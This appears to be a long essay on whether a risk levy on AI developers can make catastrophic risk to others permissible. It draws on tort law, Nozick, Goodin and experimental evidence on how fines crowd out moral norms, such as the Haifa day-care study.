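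The baseline argument also doesn't show that people see a limit and a charge the same way. The law allows the factory's 10 tons in both cases, but an onlooker might think that the factory under the limit is following the rules and the one paying tax is paying to get around them. Or she might think better of the factory that pays. An experiment like Kim's is needed to find out which reaction is more common.

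### Choosing a limit and enforcing one

Some of the disagreement comes from treating every price on pollution as a claim about how much pollution is acceptable. Heutel and Kelleher separate "policy choice", where governments use prices to decide how much harm to allow, from "target enforcement", where they use them to reach a limit chosen on other grounds.

A Pigouvian tax is a way of choosing how much pollution to allow, because economists regard whatever pollution remains under it as the efficient quantity. Goodin objects that this treats the remaining damage as "not merely all right, but actually right". The method also relies on contested ways of adding up gains and losses. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, for example, a policy is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if the losers never receive anything. Heutel and Kelleher know of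 no moral philosopher who has accepted this test. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects more broadly to treating nature as replaceable by enough consumer goods, which she compares to being willing to eat one's pet if the meat were tasty enough.

Enforcement avoids many of these problems. Suppose biologists decide that a valley can tolerate 20 tons of pollution a year from the two factories in the earlier example. The $50 tax would cut the total from 40 tons to 20, but so would any tax between $20 and $80, because the newer factory would stop polluting and the older one would carry on as before. The government can therefore choose a tax that works without claiming that a ton does $50 of harm or that the remaining 20 tons are a good thing. Goodin calls this the economists' "fallback position" because they can defend it after they stop claiming to know the ideal amount of pollution.

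If Aldred is right that a price becomes a rival account of value, governments may struggle to keep the two uses separate. Taxes and permits may also differ in whether a cut made out of conscience lowers total emissions. If a factory cuts an extra ton out of concern for its neighbours, the total falls under a tax, but under a fixed cap the cut frees a permit that another factory can use, unless somebody retires it. Heutel and Kelleher cite the philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo, who gives taxes a "theoretical edge" over permits because a permit system fixes total emissions.

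The basic formula for a risk levy lets a company impose as much risk as it is willing to pay for. Legislators could instead set the largest chance of catastrophe they would tolerate and use a levy to keep companies below it. They would no longer need to put a dollar value on human extinction, but they still could not directly measure whether a company was below the limit.

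## The view that payment cannot buy permission to endanger others

The farmer in the earlier example could accept everything economists say about taxes and limits and still believe that the AI developer had wronged her. Her complaint is about whether the developer was morally permitted to endanger her. If she is right, developers could still be wronging her even if a risk levy made them more careful.

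Some payments seem to help make an act permissible, so people who doubt that a levy can do this need to explain how it differs from those payments.

### The ship and the cabin

On the night of November 27, 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, in a storm so violent that no tug would come for her. The crew kept her tied up, replacing ropes as they broke, sometimes with stronger ones. The waves threw her against the dock, causing $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. The owner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown her against the dock. Two judges dissented because they thought the damage was an unavoidable accident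 and that people who build docks and rent them to ships accept that risk.

In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1977) describes a similar case on land. A hiker caught in a blizzard smashes the window of a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone would say that the hiker did the right thing and still owes the owner for the damage. To explain how both can be true, Feinberg uses the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it, which means infringing it wrongly. The hiker infringed the owner's rights but did not violate them.

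In 1959, the legal scholar Robert Keeton named this pattern "conditional fault". The shipowner is not at fault for damaging the dock, but he would be at fault for damaging it without paying the dock's owner for the damage. Gregory Keating, another legal scholar, defends a version of the idea. He writes in *Is There Really No Liability Without Fault?* (2017) that a person can be justified in causing a harm without being justified in failing to repair it.

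Some philosophers find it puzzling that anyone should have a duty to repair the dock if the crew had no duty to spare it. *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk* (Steel, 2025) sets out Keating's answer that the shipowner would otherwise keep all the benefit of saving the ship while the dock owner bore all the cost. Steel adds that people owe each other only limited help, mostly when a life is in danger and helping requires little sacrifice, so nobody has to give up valuable property to protect a stranger's business without compensation.

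Steel concludes that if the dock owner knew for certain that the shipowner could not pay, he could refuse to let the ship stay, as long as only property was at stake. If a company may cause a loss only because it will compensate for it, a judgment-proof company that could never pay for a catastrophe does not meet that condition.

The cabin case is different, because a penniless hiker may still break the window. The danger to the hiker's life permits the break-in, and the payment is a debt he owes afterwards. The Minnesota judges similarly said that a starving man may take food without guilt but should pay for it once he can. So the cabin case gives little support to the idea that money buys permission.

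The dock case is the better precedent for a levy, but the two differ. The crew had no time to negotiate, the $500 could restore the dock to its old condition, and the dock's owner received the money. A developer that endangers a farmer abroad and pays its own government is more like a shipowner who damages the dock and sends $500 to the city of Duluth.

### Rights that others can override for a price

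The law often lets people override a right without asking if they pay. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, gave lawyers a standard way to describe this. A property rule protects a right if anyone who wants it must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy what the right protects if they pay an amount the state sets. A right is inalienable to the extent that the holder may not sell it. All three rules can apply to one house. A private buyer needs the owner's consent, the government can take the house for a road at an official price, and the owner cannot make a valid sale while drunk.

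Their main argument for liability rules is that bargaining can fail even when a deal would help everyone. Suppose a town of 100,000 people wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. The owners value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million, and the townspeople would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, the town gets no park. If the state can set the price, the holdouts can no longer block the sale. Similarly, no driver could bargain in advance with every pedestrian she might hit, so the law lets her drive and makes her pay for certain injuries.

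A developer could use this argument too, since it cannot negotiate with eight billion people and a single holdout could block any model. It might therefore compare itself to the driver rather than a robber. Calabresi and Melamed discuss robbers because beginning law students sometimes ask why the state doesn't simply charge robbers for what they take. They answer that a robber could have asked the owner to sell. The state adds a further penalty, which they call an "undefinable kicker", to stop people from turning everyone's property rules into liability rules.

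But a liability rule compensates people for a loss, so officials have to be able to value it. Calabresi and Melamed thought that if there is no acceptable way to measure a harm, the state may have to choose between ignoring the harm and forbidding the transaction. They also gave a reason for making the right to clean air inalienable: people today might survive the pollution they agree to, but leave later generations with a danger they are "powerless to reverse". Human extinction would be even harder to value than pollution, and nobody could reverse it.

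Their reasons are mostly about efficiency and the distribution of wealth, and they acknowledge that they will say little about justice. The difficulty of asking everyone explains why a developer hasn't asked, but it doesn't show that the people the developer endangers had no right to refuse.

### Nozick on paying for harm

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick took up that problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described each person's rights as a boundary around her that others may cross with her consent. He asked why a society should ever prohibit a crossing if the person who crosses pays full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than she would have been otherwise.

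Part of his answer is practical. Suppose a thief gains $1,000 if he escapes and loses $2,000 in compensation and other costs if the police catch him. If he has a three-in-four chance of escaping, his expected gain is $750 and his expected cost is $500, so the prospect of paying won't deter him. A levy reduces this problem because the government collects it before anyone has to trace a disaster to its source.

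Nozick's objection about fairness would remain even if every thief compensated the victim. Suppose a company would pay up to $1,000 to store chemicals in your garage, and you would accept no less than $300. If the company needs your consent, you can bargain for part of the $700 difference. If it can store them without your consent as long as it compensates you, it pays you $300 and keeps the whole $700. Nozick points out that nobody has given a good reason why one side should always get the best possible deal.

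A Pigouvian tax has the same limitation. Even if the government passed all the money on to the people at risk, the tax would cover only their expected loss. A developer could earn a fortune by endangering the public, and the public would have no chance to demand a share of the profit.

Nozick's other main argument concerns fear. If the law allowed people to break one another's arms as long as they paid full compensation, most people would still be afraid, including those who were never attacked. The attackers' payments would not cover this fear, because it comes from living under the rule and cannot be traced to any one attack. So a society has reason to prohibit acts that people dread even when they expect compensation, but it can allow acts that people don't dread if they expect compensation, such as minor damage to property.

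The argument from fear applies to people who worry about AI, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with endangering people who don't know about the risk. A farmer who has never heard of language models isn't afraid of them. If fear were the only objection, a company that hid its risks would do less wrong than one that published them. The farmer's complaint must rest on the danger itself, or on the fact that nobody asked her permission.

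Nozick recognized that risky acts raise a separate difficulty, since most of them harm no one. A society could prohibit such an act, allow it and require payment only to those it injures, or allow it if the actor pays everyone exposed, whether or not the harm occurs. Under the last rule, the people exposed could pool their payments to help anyone who was harmed.

A risk levy resembles that last rule, except that the government usually keeps the money. Nozick suggested in a footnote that a state could spend penalties on its own activities, because the victims of the criminals it caught would already have received full compensation. But a levy is not charged on top of compensation. If the farmer receives nothing, Nozick's reason for letting the state keep the money doesn't apply.

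### Goodin on indulgences

Sinners bought indulgences hoping to reduce their punishment after death. In *Selling Environmental Indulgences*, Goodin (1994) developed the comparison between indulgences and pollution charges into several distinct objections.

One objection is that the seller does not own what it sells. The church offered God's forgiveness, which was not its to sell. *Market Based Solutions* summarizes Goodin as arguing that green taxes similarly amount to "selling rights to destroy nature". Dirix and colleagues trace this objection to the idea that neither a regulator nor a polluter can issue pardons on nature's behalf.

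A risk levy raises the question of whether a government can release a developer from what it owes the people it endangers. Governments approve airports and chemical plants that put some citizens at risk, and most people accept that they may do so, even though governments don't own their citizens' lives. This suggests that a government needs authority over the decision more than it needs ownership of the lives at risk. Elections and courts help give it that authority because the people at risk can use them to object. The farmer has no vote in the developer's country. A treaty between the two governments might give her some say, but people not yet born would still have none.

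Goodin also argued that money may be the wrong reason to forgive or permit an act. A priest might forgive a sinner because she is sorry, but he shouldn't forgive her because she is rich. Likewise, a government might let a developer train a model because the developer has made it very safe or because the people at risk stand to gain a great deal from it, but a payment of $1 billion isn't evidence of either.

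Defenders of the fee can reply that a safer developer pays less. That is an advantage, but a developer with enough money could pay the full fee and leave the danger as it was, so its permission would depend on its wealth.

### Paying people who may not survive

The simplest argument against paying for catastrophic risk is that the victims may be dead. In another of Thomson's cases, which Feinberg retells, a murderous attacker drives a tank at you with a child tied to the front, and you can save yourself only by blowing up the tank. Feinberg thinks that self-defence justifies you, but that you have infringed the child's right to life and must make amends in some way to her parents, since you cannot make amends to her. If everyone died in an AI disaster, no parents or heirs would be alive to receive payment.

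This objection is stronger against liability than against a levy. Compensation after a fatal accident cannot leave the victim as well off as before, but a person can accept money beforehand for a small risk of death, as workers do when they take higher pay for dangerous jobs. So the developer could in principle compensate the farmer for the risk.

The amount would have to be much larger than the fee of $1 billion a year in the earlier example, which was based on a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss. That fee comes to 12.5 cents for each of eight billion people. Suppose the disaster would kill one person in a hundred. The farmer's risk of dying from it is then one in a million each year. If she and everyone else would want $10 to accept that risk, the developer owes $80 billion a year, 80 times the fee. These figures are also invented. The fee is so low because $10 trillion works out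 at only $125,000 for each of the 80 million people who would die.

Even that calculation is troubling, because if developers owe people only enough to leave them no worse off, the poorest people are the cheapest to endanger. A poor farmer might settle for 50 cents because she needs the money, while a rich one might demand $100.

Under most levies, though, the farmer would get nothing. That would not matter under the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers. Heutel and Kelleher point out that a change could then count as an improvement even if it made the richest people better off at the expense of the poorest. If the payment never reaches the farmer, it cannot settle what the developer owes her.

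Defenders might answer that she could receive something better than cash. If the government spends the levy on safety research, as Trout proposes, and the research reduces her risk by more than the developer added, she is safer than if the developer had never trained the model. That meets Nozick's definition of full compensation. I think this is their best reply, but the research would have to work before the disaster. The government would also have to show that it wouldn't have paid for the same research anyway.

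The farmer still hasn't agreed to any of this. If a surgeon operated on her without asking and left her healthier, she could reasonably object that the choice was hers. She may also be someone who would refuse to gamble with human survival at any price. Charging a levy means treating that refusal as if it were only a very high price.

### The risks of ordinary life

But if nobody could endanger others without their consent, the farmer couldn't drive to market. Keating, in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, quotes a 1970 American government study of "good" drivers in Washington, D.C., meaning those with no accidents in five years. They made at least nine errors in an average five minutes of driving. Each error puts other people at some risk, and drivers pay for it only if they hit someone.

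Almost everything people do puts others at some risk, so a right against all exposure to risk would forbid almost everything. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff called this "the problem of paralysis" in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, their 2012 survey of the field. Nozick had already doubted that a theory of natural rights could provide a principled way to decide how likely a harm must be before a risky act becomes unacceptable.

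Hayenhjelm and Wolff note that the alternative of allowing any risk whose total benefits exceed its total costs can sacrifice a few people for the convenience of many. They also consider contractualism, the view that an act is permissible if one could justify it to each person affected, but find it hard to say exactly how this should work for risk. They find this hardest for new dangers that threaten huge numbers of people at once, such as climate change.

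One way to tell driving from more troubling risks is to ask whether people impose them on each other. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, proposed that courts look at the degree of risk each side imposes on the other. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, so neither has much to complain about until one drives unusually badly. A pilot who flies over a farmhouse exposes the farmer to a danger she doesn't impose on him. Catastrophic AI risk is much more like the aeroplane, because the people at risk pose no comparable danger to the developer.

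The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that a person may be exposed to a risk only if this is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can pass this test even for someone who never drives, because she benefits from ambulances and food deliveries. An AI developer could argue that the farmer will gain from new medicines and better crops. But that depends on whether she can afford them, and she can fairly ask for more than a promise that she will benefit.

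In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick argues that we should judge a risk by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. A vaccine that kills a few children can be justifiable to every child if it improves each child's chance of survival. By this standard, the farmer may have no complaint if AI is more likely to save her life than to end it. John Oberdiek is less permissive in *Imposing Risk* (2017), arguing that imposing a risk can reduce a person's autonomy by closing off safe options, even if no harm follows. A payment might make up for some of that loss, but it wouldn't restore those options.

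Considering each person's risk separately also overlooks the difference between scattered deaths and everyone dying at once. A danger that gives each of eight billion people a separate one in a million chance of dying poses the same risk to each person as a danger with a one in a million chance of killing everyone together. The first would kill about 8,000 people and leave the world much as it was, while the second would probably kill nobody but might end human history. Even if a developer could justify the shared risk to everyone alive and pay each of them for it, that would not settle whether it may put at risk everyone who might live afterwards.

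The everyday-risk argument therefore rules out a ban on all unconsented risk, but it doesn't show that a levy makes a catastrophic risk permissible. Some risks are so small that people may impose them without paying. Few would say that a developer may impose a 1 in 10 chance of extinction if the fee is high enough. Keeton's conditional fault fits the cases in between, where an act is reasonable but it would be unfair to leave others with the losses. A levy could play the same role as compensation does there only if the danger were already low enough to justify on other grounds and the farmer got something for bearing it.

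## The view that a fee's design decides how it is read

Some economists and legal scholars think a government might be able to design a levy so that nobody mistakes payment for permission, even if the levy can't settle what the developer owes the farmer. They hold that a payment has no fixed meaning. Twenty dollars can be a tip, a bribe or a fine, and people work out which from who asks for it and why. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) gives the example of presents. Economists know that cash is the perfect gift, since the recipient can choose what to buy, but few of them give it to their families at the holidays because it doesn't show any thought.

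If charges work the same way, Sandel could be right about some of them and wrong about others, depending on how governments design them.

### Prices slope and sanctions jump

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter 1984) distinguishes prices from sanctions and discusses how people respond to each. According to a summary in *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, a 1985 column of reviews from the Cato Institute, Cooter started from what lawyers and economists each overlooked. Lawyers tended to see every law as a command backed by a threat, and so overlooked that officials can't run an economy efficiently by giving orders. Economists tended to see every law as a list of prices, and overlooked that some misbehaviour shouldn't be for sale.

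A price rises smoothly with the amount of harm, as the factory's bill did under the $50 tax. A sanction jumps at the line between what the law permits and what it forbids. If the penalty for breaking the 10-ton limit is $5,000, the factory's costs under the two rules are:

price: cost = $50 × tons

sanction: cost = $0 up to 10 tons, $5,000 above 10 tons

Because a penalty jumps at the limit, a government that uses sanctions needs to know where to draw the line, while one that uses prices needs to know how much harm each act does. If officials raise the tax from $50 to $60 a ton, every factory that can cut a ton for $55 now does so. If they raise the penalty from $5,000 to $6,000, almost nothing happens, because $5,000 was already enough to keep most factories below the limit. But if they lower the limit from 10 tons to 9, most factories near the limit will cut a ton.

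Cooter concluded that each suits a different kind of official ignorance. An inspector can measure the sulphur leaving a chimney without knowing how much sulphur the country should put up with, so a price is the better tool. Nobody can say how much harm a surgeon did by operating with dirty hands on a particular Tuesday, but everyone knows she should have washed them, so a sanction works better. (With a catastrophic risk, officials may know neither the harm nor the right limit.)

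Cooter distinguishes prices from sanctions in practice by whether the payer's state of mind matters. A price depends on the harm and is the same for the careless and the malicious, while a sanction is usually heavier for people who meant to do wrong and needn't vary with the harm. Kelman had complained that pollution charges ignore motives, which by Cooter's test makes them prices.

Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?* notes that some people treat a sanction as a price by multiplying the penalty by their chance of being caught. A factory owner who thinks inspectors will catch her one time in ten might regard the $5,000 penalty as a $500 charge. Migotti (2024), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, argues that penalties and prices remain different even though some penalties can easily be made to look just like prices. He rejects the argument that, because both attach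 a cost to an action, they amount to the same thing in practice. He may be right that they differ, but the stigma argument concerns how people perceive a penalty.

### What people learn from a charge

A charge can also change what people believe about the act and about each other. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, model a government that knows something its citizens don't, such as how harmful a pollutant is or how many people already try to avoid it. Citizens see what the government charges and draw their own conclusions. Each of them then complies if

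conscience + reputation + fee avoided ≥ cost of complying

Conscience here depends on how much a person cares about others and how much harm she thinks she would do. Reputation is the difference between how others regard people who comply and people who don't.

A factory owner can fit a filter for $100. Fitting it is worth $50 to her for a clean conscience, $20 for her reputation and $20 for avoiding a fee. The total is $90, so she doesn't fit it. But if she takes the fee as a sign that the smoke is worse than she had realized, a clean conscience might become worth $65 to her. The total is then $105, and she fits the filter. If she already knows about the smoke but is unsure how much other owners care, she might instead conclude that the government needs a fee because hardly anyone complies willingly, and that nobody will think badly of her for polluting. If fitting the filter is then worth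 only $5 to her for her reputation, the total is $75.

Bénabou and Tirole argue that a government that knows more than the public about the harm should charge more than it otherwise would, because a high charge is evidence of serious harm. They advise a government that knows more about how public-spirited people are to charge less in many cases, because a low charge suggests that most people behave well without being forced to. This advice applies only where incentives are costly to use, because a government that could use them for free would set whatever charge produced the behaviour it wanted.

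The effect of a fine or payment also depends on how many people already comply. When nearly everyone does, those who don't are presumably the worst people, so the stigma is severe and even a small fine can have a large effect. Acts that hardly anyone performs, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, earn great honour, and payment takes some of that honour away. On this account, a fee for doing something that most people already avoid could strengthen the norm against it.

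Bénabou and Tirole's model also allows for a version of what the critics fear. If a government relies on strong incentives in one part of life, people may decide that others are generally selfish and behave worse in parts it can't supervise. Bénabou and Tirole suggest this as one reason the public dislikes tradable pollution permits.

In an experiment they describe, by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2013), people drew this sort of conclusion. Players worked in pairs on a task whose payoff depended on the lower of their two efforts. When the experimenters imposed penalties for shirking, effort rose. In another version, a third party who had watched the previous round chose whether to impose the penalties. Players who had been working hard took them as evidence that their partners had been slacking, and cut their own effort.

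In Bénabou and Tirole's model, though, these conclusions never outweigh the incentive, so a higher charge still produces more compliance overall. For a charge to backfire, the model would have to include people who also differ in how much they value money and reputation. The model therefore shows why a charge might disappoint its supporters, but not how it could do worse than no charge.

### When a fee backfires

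As the example of the $51 carbon tax showed, a fee backfires when it removes more deterrence than it adds. If conscience and disapproval deter an act as much as a charge of *m* dollars would, and a fee of *f* dollars removes a share *c* of that deterrence, then total deterrence changes from *m* to *f* + (1 − *c*)*m*. The fee therefore backfires when *f* < *cm*.

Suppose the moral cost is $30 and any fee destroys half of it, so *cm* is $15. The table compares a $10 fee with a $40 fee, then shows what happens if the government repeals each one and the norm doesn't recover.

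| | Before the fee | With the fee | After repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 fee | $30 | $25 | $15 |
| $40 fee | $30 | $55 | $15 |

The $10 fee leaves people less deterred than they were when the act was free. The $40 fee deters them more than the norm did, but by less than the $70 a planner would expect from adding the fee to the norm. Repealing the large fee, however, does as much damage as repealing the small one. Once half the norm has gone, the government has to keep a fee of at least $15 permanently to restore the original deterrent. This is a problem for anyone who wants to try a charge for a few years, and it counts against the expiry date that Trout wants for his scheme.

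A fee larger than the original moral cost can't backfire while it is in force, unless it makes people so resentful that they want to do the harm. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a possible case. In December 2001, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days, and docked the pay of anyone who took more. On Christmas and New Year's Day, ten times as many firefighters called in sick as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the next year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. They were apparently angry, though some may also have taken the limit as an allowance of 15 days. The quarrel over bonuses makes it hard to separate the two explanations.

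Bénabou and Tirole cite a study by Besley, Jensen and Persson of local taxes in England and Wales, which suggests that a damaged norm can take well over a decade to recover. About 97 percent of people had been paying before the government replaced a property tax with a deeply unpopular poll tax in 1990. Evasion then rose to about 15 percent. The poll tax was gone by 1993, but evasion was still above its old level in 2009. People had resented the poll tax as unfair, so the episode is weak evidence on whether a fee would damage a norm.

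### The mere presence of a charge, and its size

The formula treats *c* as a fixed number, but it could depend on the fee. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes separate two possibilities. In categorical crowding out, the mere presence of a payment does the damage, however small the payment is. In marginal crowding out, the damage grows with the amount. If *a* is the share of the norm that disappears as soon as there is any fee, and *b* is the further share that each dollar destroys, then *c* = *a* + *bf*. With a fee, their equation becomes

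deterrence = *f* + (1 − *a* − *bf*)*m*

The two kinds of damage call for different remedies. If all the damage comes from the presence of a fee, a small fee may backfire but a large enough one will work, as in the table above. If it all comes from the fee's size, raising the fee may make things worse. Suppose a norm deters as much as a $30 fee would, and each dollar charged destroys 4 percent of that norm. A $10 fee then leaves $28 of total deterrence, and a $25 fee destroys the norm and leaves only $25. The government has to charge more than $30 to increase deterrence above its original level.

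Bowles and Polanía-Reyes looked for both crowding out and crowding in across 50 experiments by economists, with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. Crowding out was common. Crowding in, where a payment strengthens people's better motives, was less common but appeared in about three studies in ten. All 50 experiments were games in which helping others cost the player something, so there was always some generosity for a payment to affect. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes therefore warn that the results don't show how widespread crowding out is in real economies.

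In one experiment, Irlenbusch and Ruchala had 192 German students contribute to a common project, with a bonus in some rounds for whoever gave the most.

| Average contribution | No bonus | Bonus of 12 | Bonus of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for selfish players | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| What players gave | 37 | 38 | 53 |
| Difference | 12 | 8 | 3 |

Players gave more under the large bonus even though about three quarters of their original generosity had disappeared, because the bonus would have led even selfish players to give almost as much. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the presence of a bonus, whatever its size, removed 21 percent of the original generosity. The rest of the loss works out at about 0.9 percent for each unit of bonus. They had data on only two bonus sizes, so they had to assume that the loss grew linearly between them.

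A study by Heyman and Ariely comes closer to the backfire condition. They asked people how willing they would be to help a stranger load a sofa into a van. People offered a small payment were much less willing than people offered nothing, while those offered a moderate payment were the most willing. However, participants only said what they would do, and the payment was a reward for helping rather than a fee for doing harm.

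Cardenas tested a fine and found the opposite of what the critics would predict. He asked rural Colombians who depended on shared natural resources to play a game about how much of a shared resource to take. With no fine, they took 44 percent less than selfish players would have. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55 percent less than selfish players facing the same fine would have. The fine had apparently strengthened their restraint by a quarter. In the earlier example, *c* would be −0.25, and a $10 fee would raise deterrence from $30 to $47.50. A larger fine made almost no further difference. Cardenas thought the villagers had treated the fine as a reminder that they were all using the same resource.

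### Features that might stop a charge looking like a price

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that well-designed fines can minimize crowding out and sometimes reverse it. According to Kranton (2021), Bowles is similarly hopeful in his later book, *The Moral Economy*, where he argues that attentive policymakers can make incentives and social norms reinforce each other. Four design features follow from the arguments so far, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

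A government can say explicitly that the act is wrong and that paying doesn't excuse it. This would supply the official judgment that Kelman thought charges lacked. In *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, Cooter (1999) argued that when courts express indignation, they help people predict how others will behave. That matters when people will do the right thing only if they expect others to do it too. A 2021 study of the British COVID-19 lockdown, described by Bénabou and Tirole, offers some support. After the government announced the rules, many more people believed that others approved of social distancing, and this change was more closely associated with people staying at home than the weak enforcement was. But a lockdown is a prohibition, so its success doesn't show that adding a statement of condemnation to a fee would change how people see the fee.

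A fee could also rise the longer a polluter stays above a set level. A factory might pay $50 a ton in its first year above that level, $100 in its second and $200 in its third, even though each ton does the same damage. By Cooter's test, this would make the charge more like a sanction, because the factory would be paying extra for persisting and not for doing more harm. A charge that rises only because each further ton does more harm would still be a price. Dirix and colleagues proposed an escalating tax based on similar reasoning, but whether it would change anyone's opinion of heavy polluters is conjecture.

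The evidence is better for combining a charge with a ban above some limit. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), whose experiments Bénabou and Tirole cite, found that stigma jumps when someone crosses a legal threshold such as a speed limit. A factory that pays tax on its first 10 tons but may not release an eleventh would therefore still face stigma for releasing it. But a jump at the limit also means that people judge conduct just below it much more leniently, so the ban could protect the norm against large harms while doing nothing for the norm against smaller ones.

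A government can also keep the payer liable for harm. A buyer usually owes nothing more after paying, so a company that pays the fee and must still compensate its victims looks less like a customer. Trout's indemnity does the opposite. This argument is a plausible conjecture, but keeping liability could charge a company twice for the same expected harm. The overcharge would be small for a company that could never pay for the worst outcomes. For the developer in the first section, liability would add an expected cost of only $50 million a year to the $1 billion fee.

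Researchers have tested two other features more directly: who chooses the charge and who profits from it. Bénabou and Tirole report an experiment in which Tyran and Feld used a penalty too small to make contributing to a group project worthwhile for a selfish player. The penalty had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but players contributed significantly more when they had voted for it. Much of the difference arose because players who saw strong support for the penalty expected others to contribute. It is less clear that voting would have this effect with a pollution charge, where most voters are victims of the pollution and the companies that pay have no vote.

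Fehr and Rockenbach studied people who could use a fine for their own benefit. One player, the investor, sent money to another, the trustee. The experimenters tripled the money, and the trustee decided how much to give back. Some investors could threaten to fine a trustee who returned too little. Trustees gave back less to investors who made the threat, and more to investors who could have made it but didn't. Only a third of investors chose not to threaten, and they earned 50 percent more than those who did. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes explain such results as "bad news" about the person who sets the incentive. The trustees learned that the investor was selfish or didn't trust them. If that explanation is right, a government that seems to want the money more than the cleaner air would have more trouble protecting the norm.

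These features can also work against one another. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe experiments in which people lost interest in doing good because they felt someone was trying to control them. Toddlers under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but helped 40 percent less after receiving a toy for it. A charge combined with official condemnation, rising penalties and a ban is less like a price, but it is also more controlling. A plain tax leaves people to make up their own minds. This difference may not matter for a company, which has no conscience, but it could matter for its engineers and managers.

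The view is also too easy to defend after the fact. If a charge backfires, as the day-care fines in the next section did, defenders can say that it was too small or too much like a price. If another charge works, they can credit its design. To show that design makes the difference, they would have to predict which charges will damage the norm. A government could help test such predictions by introducing the same fee in two similar regions, with a law condemning the act in only one of them.

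## Whether a charge weakens the restraint of those who pay it

The best-known evidence that a charge can backfire comes from parents who picked up their children late from day care. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, from January to June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child for no extra pay. The contract parents signed stated the closing time but no penalty for missing it.

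For the first four weeks of the 20-week study, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. They then picked six of the centres at random to introduce a fine, while the other four never had one. At the start of week 5, each of the six posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 new Israeli shekels (NIS), about $2.70, for each child collected after 4:10. The owners added the fines to the monthly bill and kept the money. At the start of week 17 they dropped the fine without explanation.

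| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine seemed to work in week 5, when late pick-ups fell to 6.5 per centre, but they rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 over the next three weeks. They averaged 18.5 a week from week 9 until the fine ended, and ending it made almost no difference. Most parents still came on time. With about 34 children at each centre and a five-day week, the share of pick-ups that were late rose from roughly 5 percent to 11 percent.

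The NIS 10 charge was small, but it was about the going rate for the extra care. Parents paid NIS 1,400 a month for each child, so one late pick-up added less than 1 percent to the bill, and the fine for illegal parking was NIS 75. A babysitter earned NIS 15 to 20 an hour, so NIS 10 would have bought 30 to 40 minutes of a babysitter's time, and few parents were later than that. A parent stuck at work would also have had trouble finding a babysitter for half an hour.

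### Two explanations for the rise

In one of Gneezy and Rustichini's two explanations, the parents are entirely selfish and only fear restrains them. The contract didn't say what would happen to a parent who was late too often. The owner might do nothing or might expel the child, so parents were careful not to provoke her. The fine then showed them what she does when she is annoyed, and they concluded that they had nothing worse to fear. They still believed this after she dropped the fine.

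Let *q* be the chance that one more late pick-up gets the child expelled, *K* the cost of an expulsion to the parent and *f* the fine. Before the fine, a selfish parent comes late only if the delay is worth more than *qK* to her. Once she thinks the fine is the worst that can happen, she comes late whenever the delay is worth more than *f*. The fine therefore increases lateness if

*f* < *qK*

Suppose a parent thinks that being late carries a 1 in 100 chance of an expulsion that would cost her NIS 3,000 in trouble and lost work (these figures are invented). Her fear deters her as much as a charge of NIS 30 would. If staying to the end of a meeting is worth NIS 20 to her, she leaves early when there is no fine. The fine removes her fear, so she stays and pays NIS 10. When the owner drops the fine, she still stays, and now pays nothing. This is the backfire condition from the previous section,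 with fear in place of shame.

Gneezy and Rustichini's formal model has strict owners, who can expel a child, and mild ones, who can only impose a fine. Parents can't tell which type an owner is until she acts, and a fine shows them that she is mild. In Haifa, though, the fine was the researchers' idea, so parents who reasoned this way were judging the owner by an idea that wasn't hers. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that lateness may encourage more lateness. A teacher who is already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for another, so a parent who expects others to be late has less reason to hurry.

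In their other explanation, conscience restrains parents. Parents see a teacher who waits with their child as doing them a favour, and feel they shouldn't take advantage of her patience. The fine turns her time into a service with a price, and people may buy as much of a service as they like. This explanation requires parents to treat the fine as a price, even though it looked more like one of Cooter's sanctions because it jumped from nothing to NIS 10 at 4:10 and didn't rise with further delay. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, the researchers also have to assume "once a commodity, always a commodity". They admit that using three norms to explain three facts "may not look optimal".

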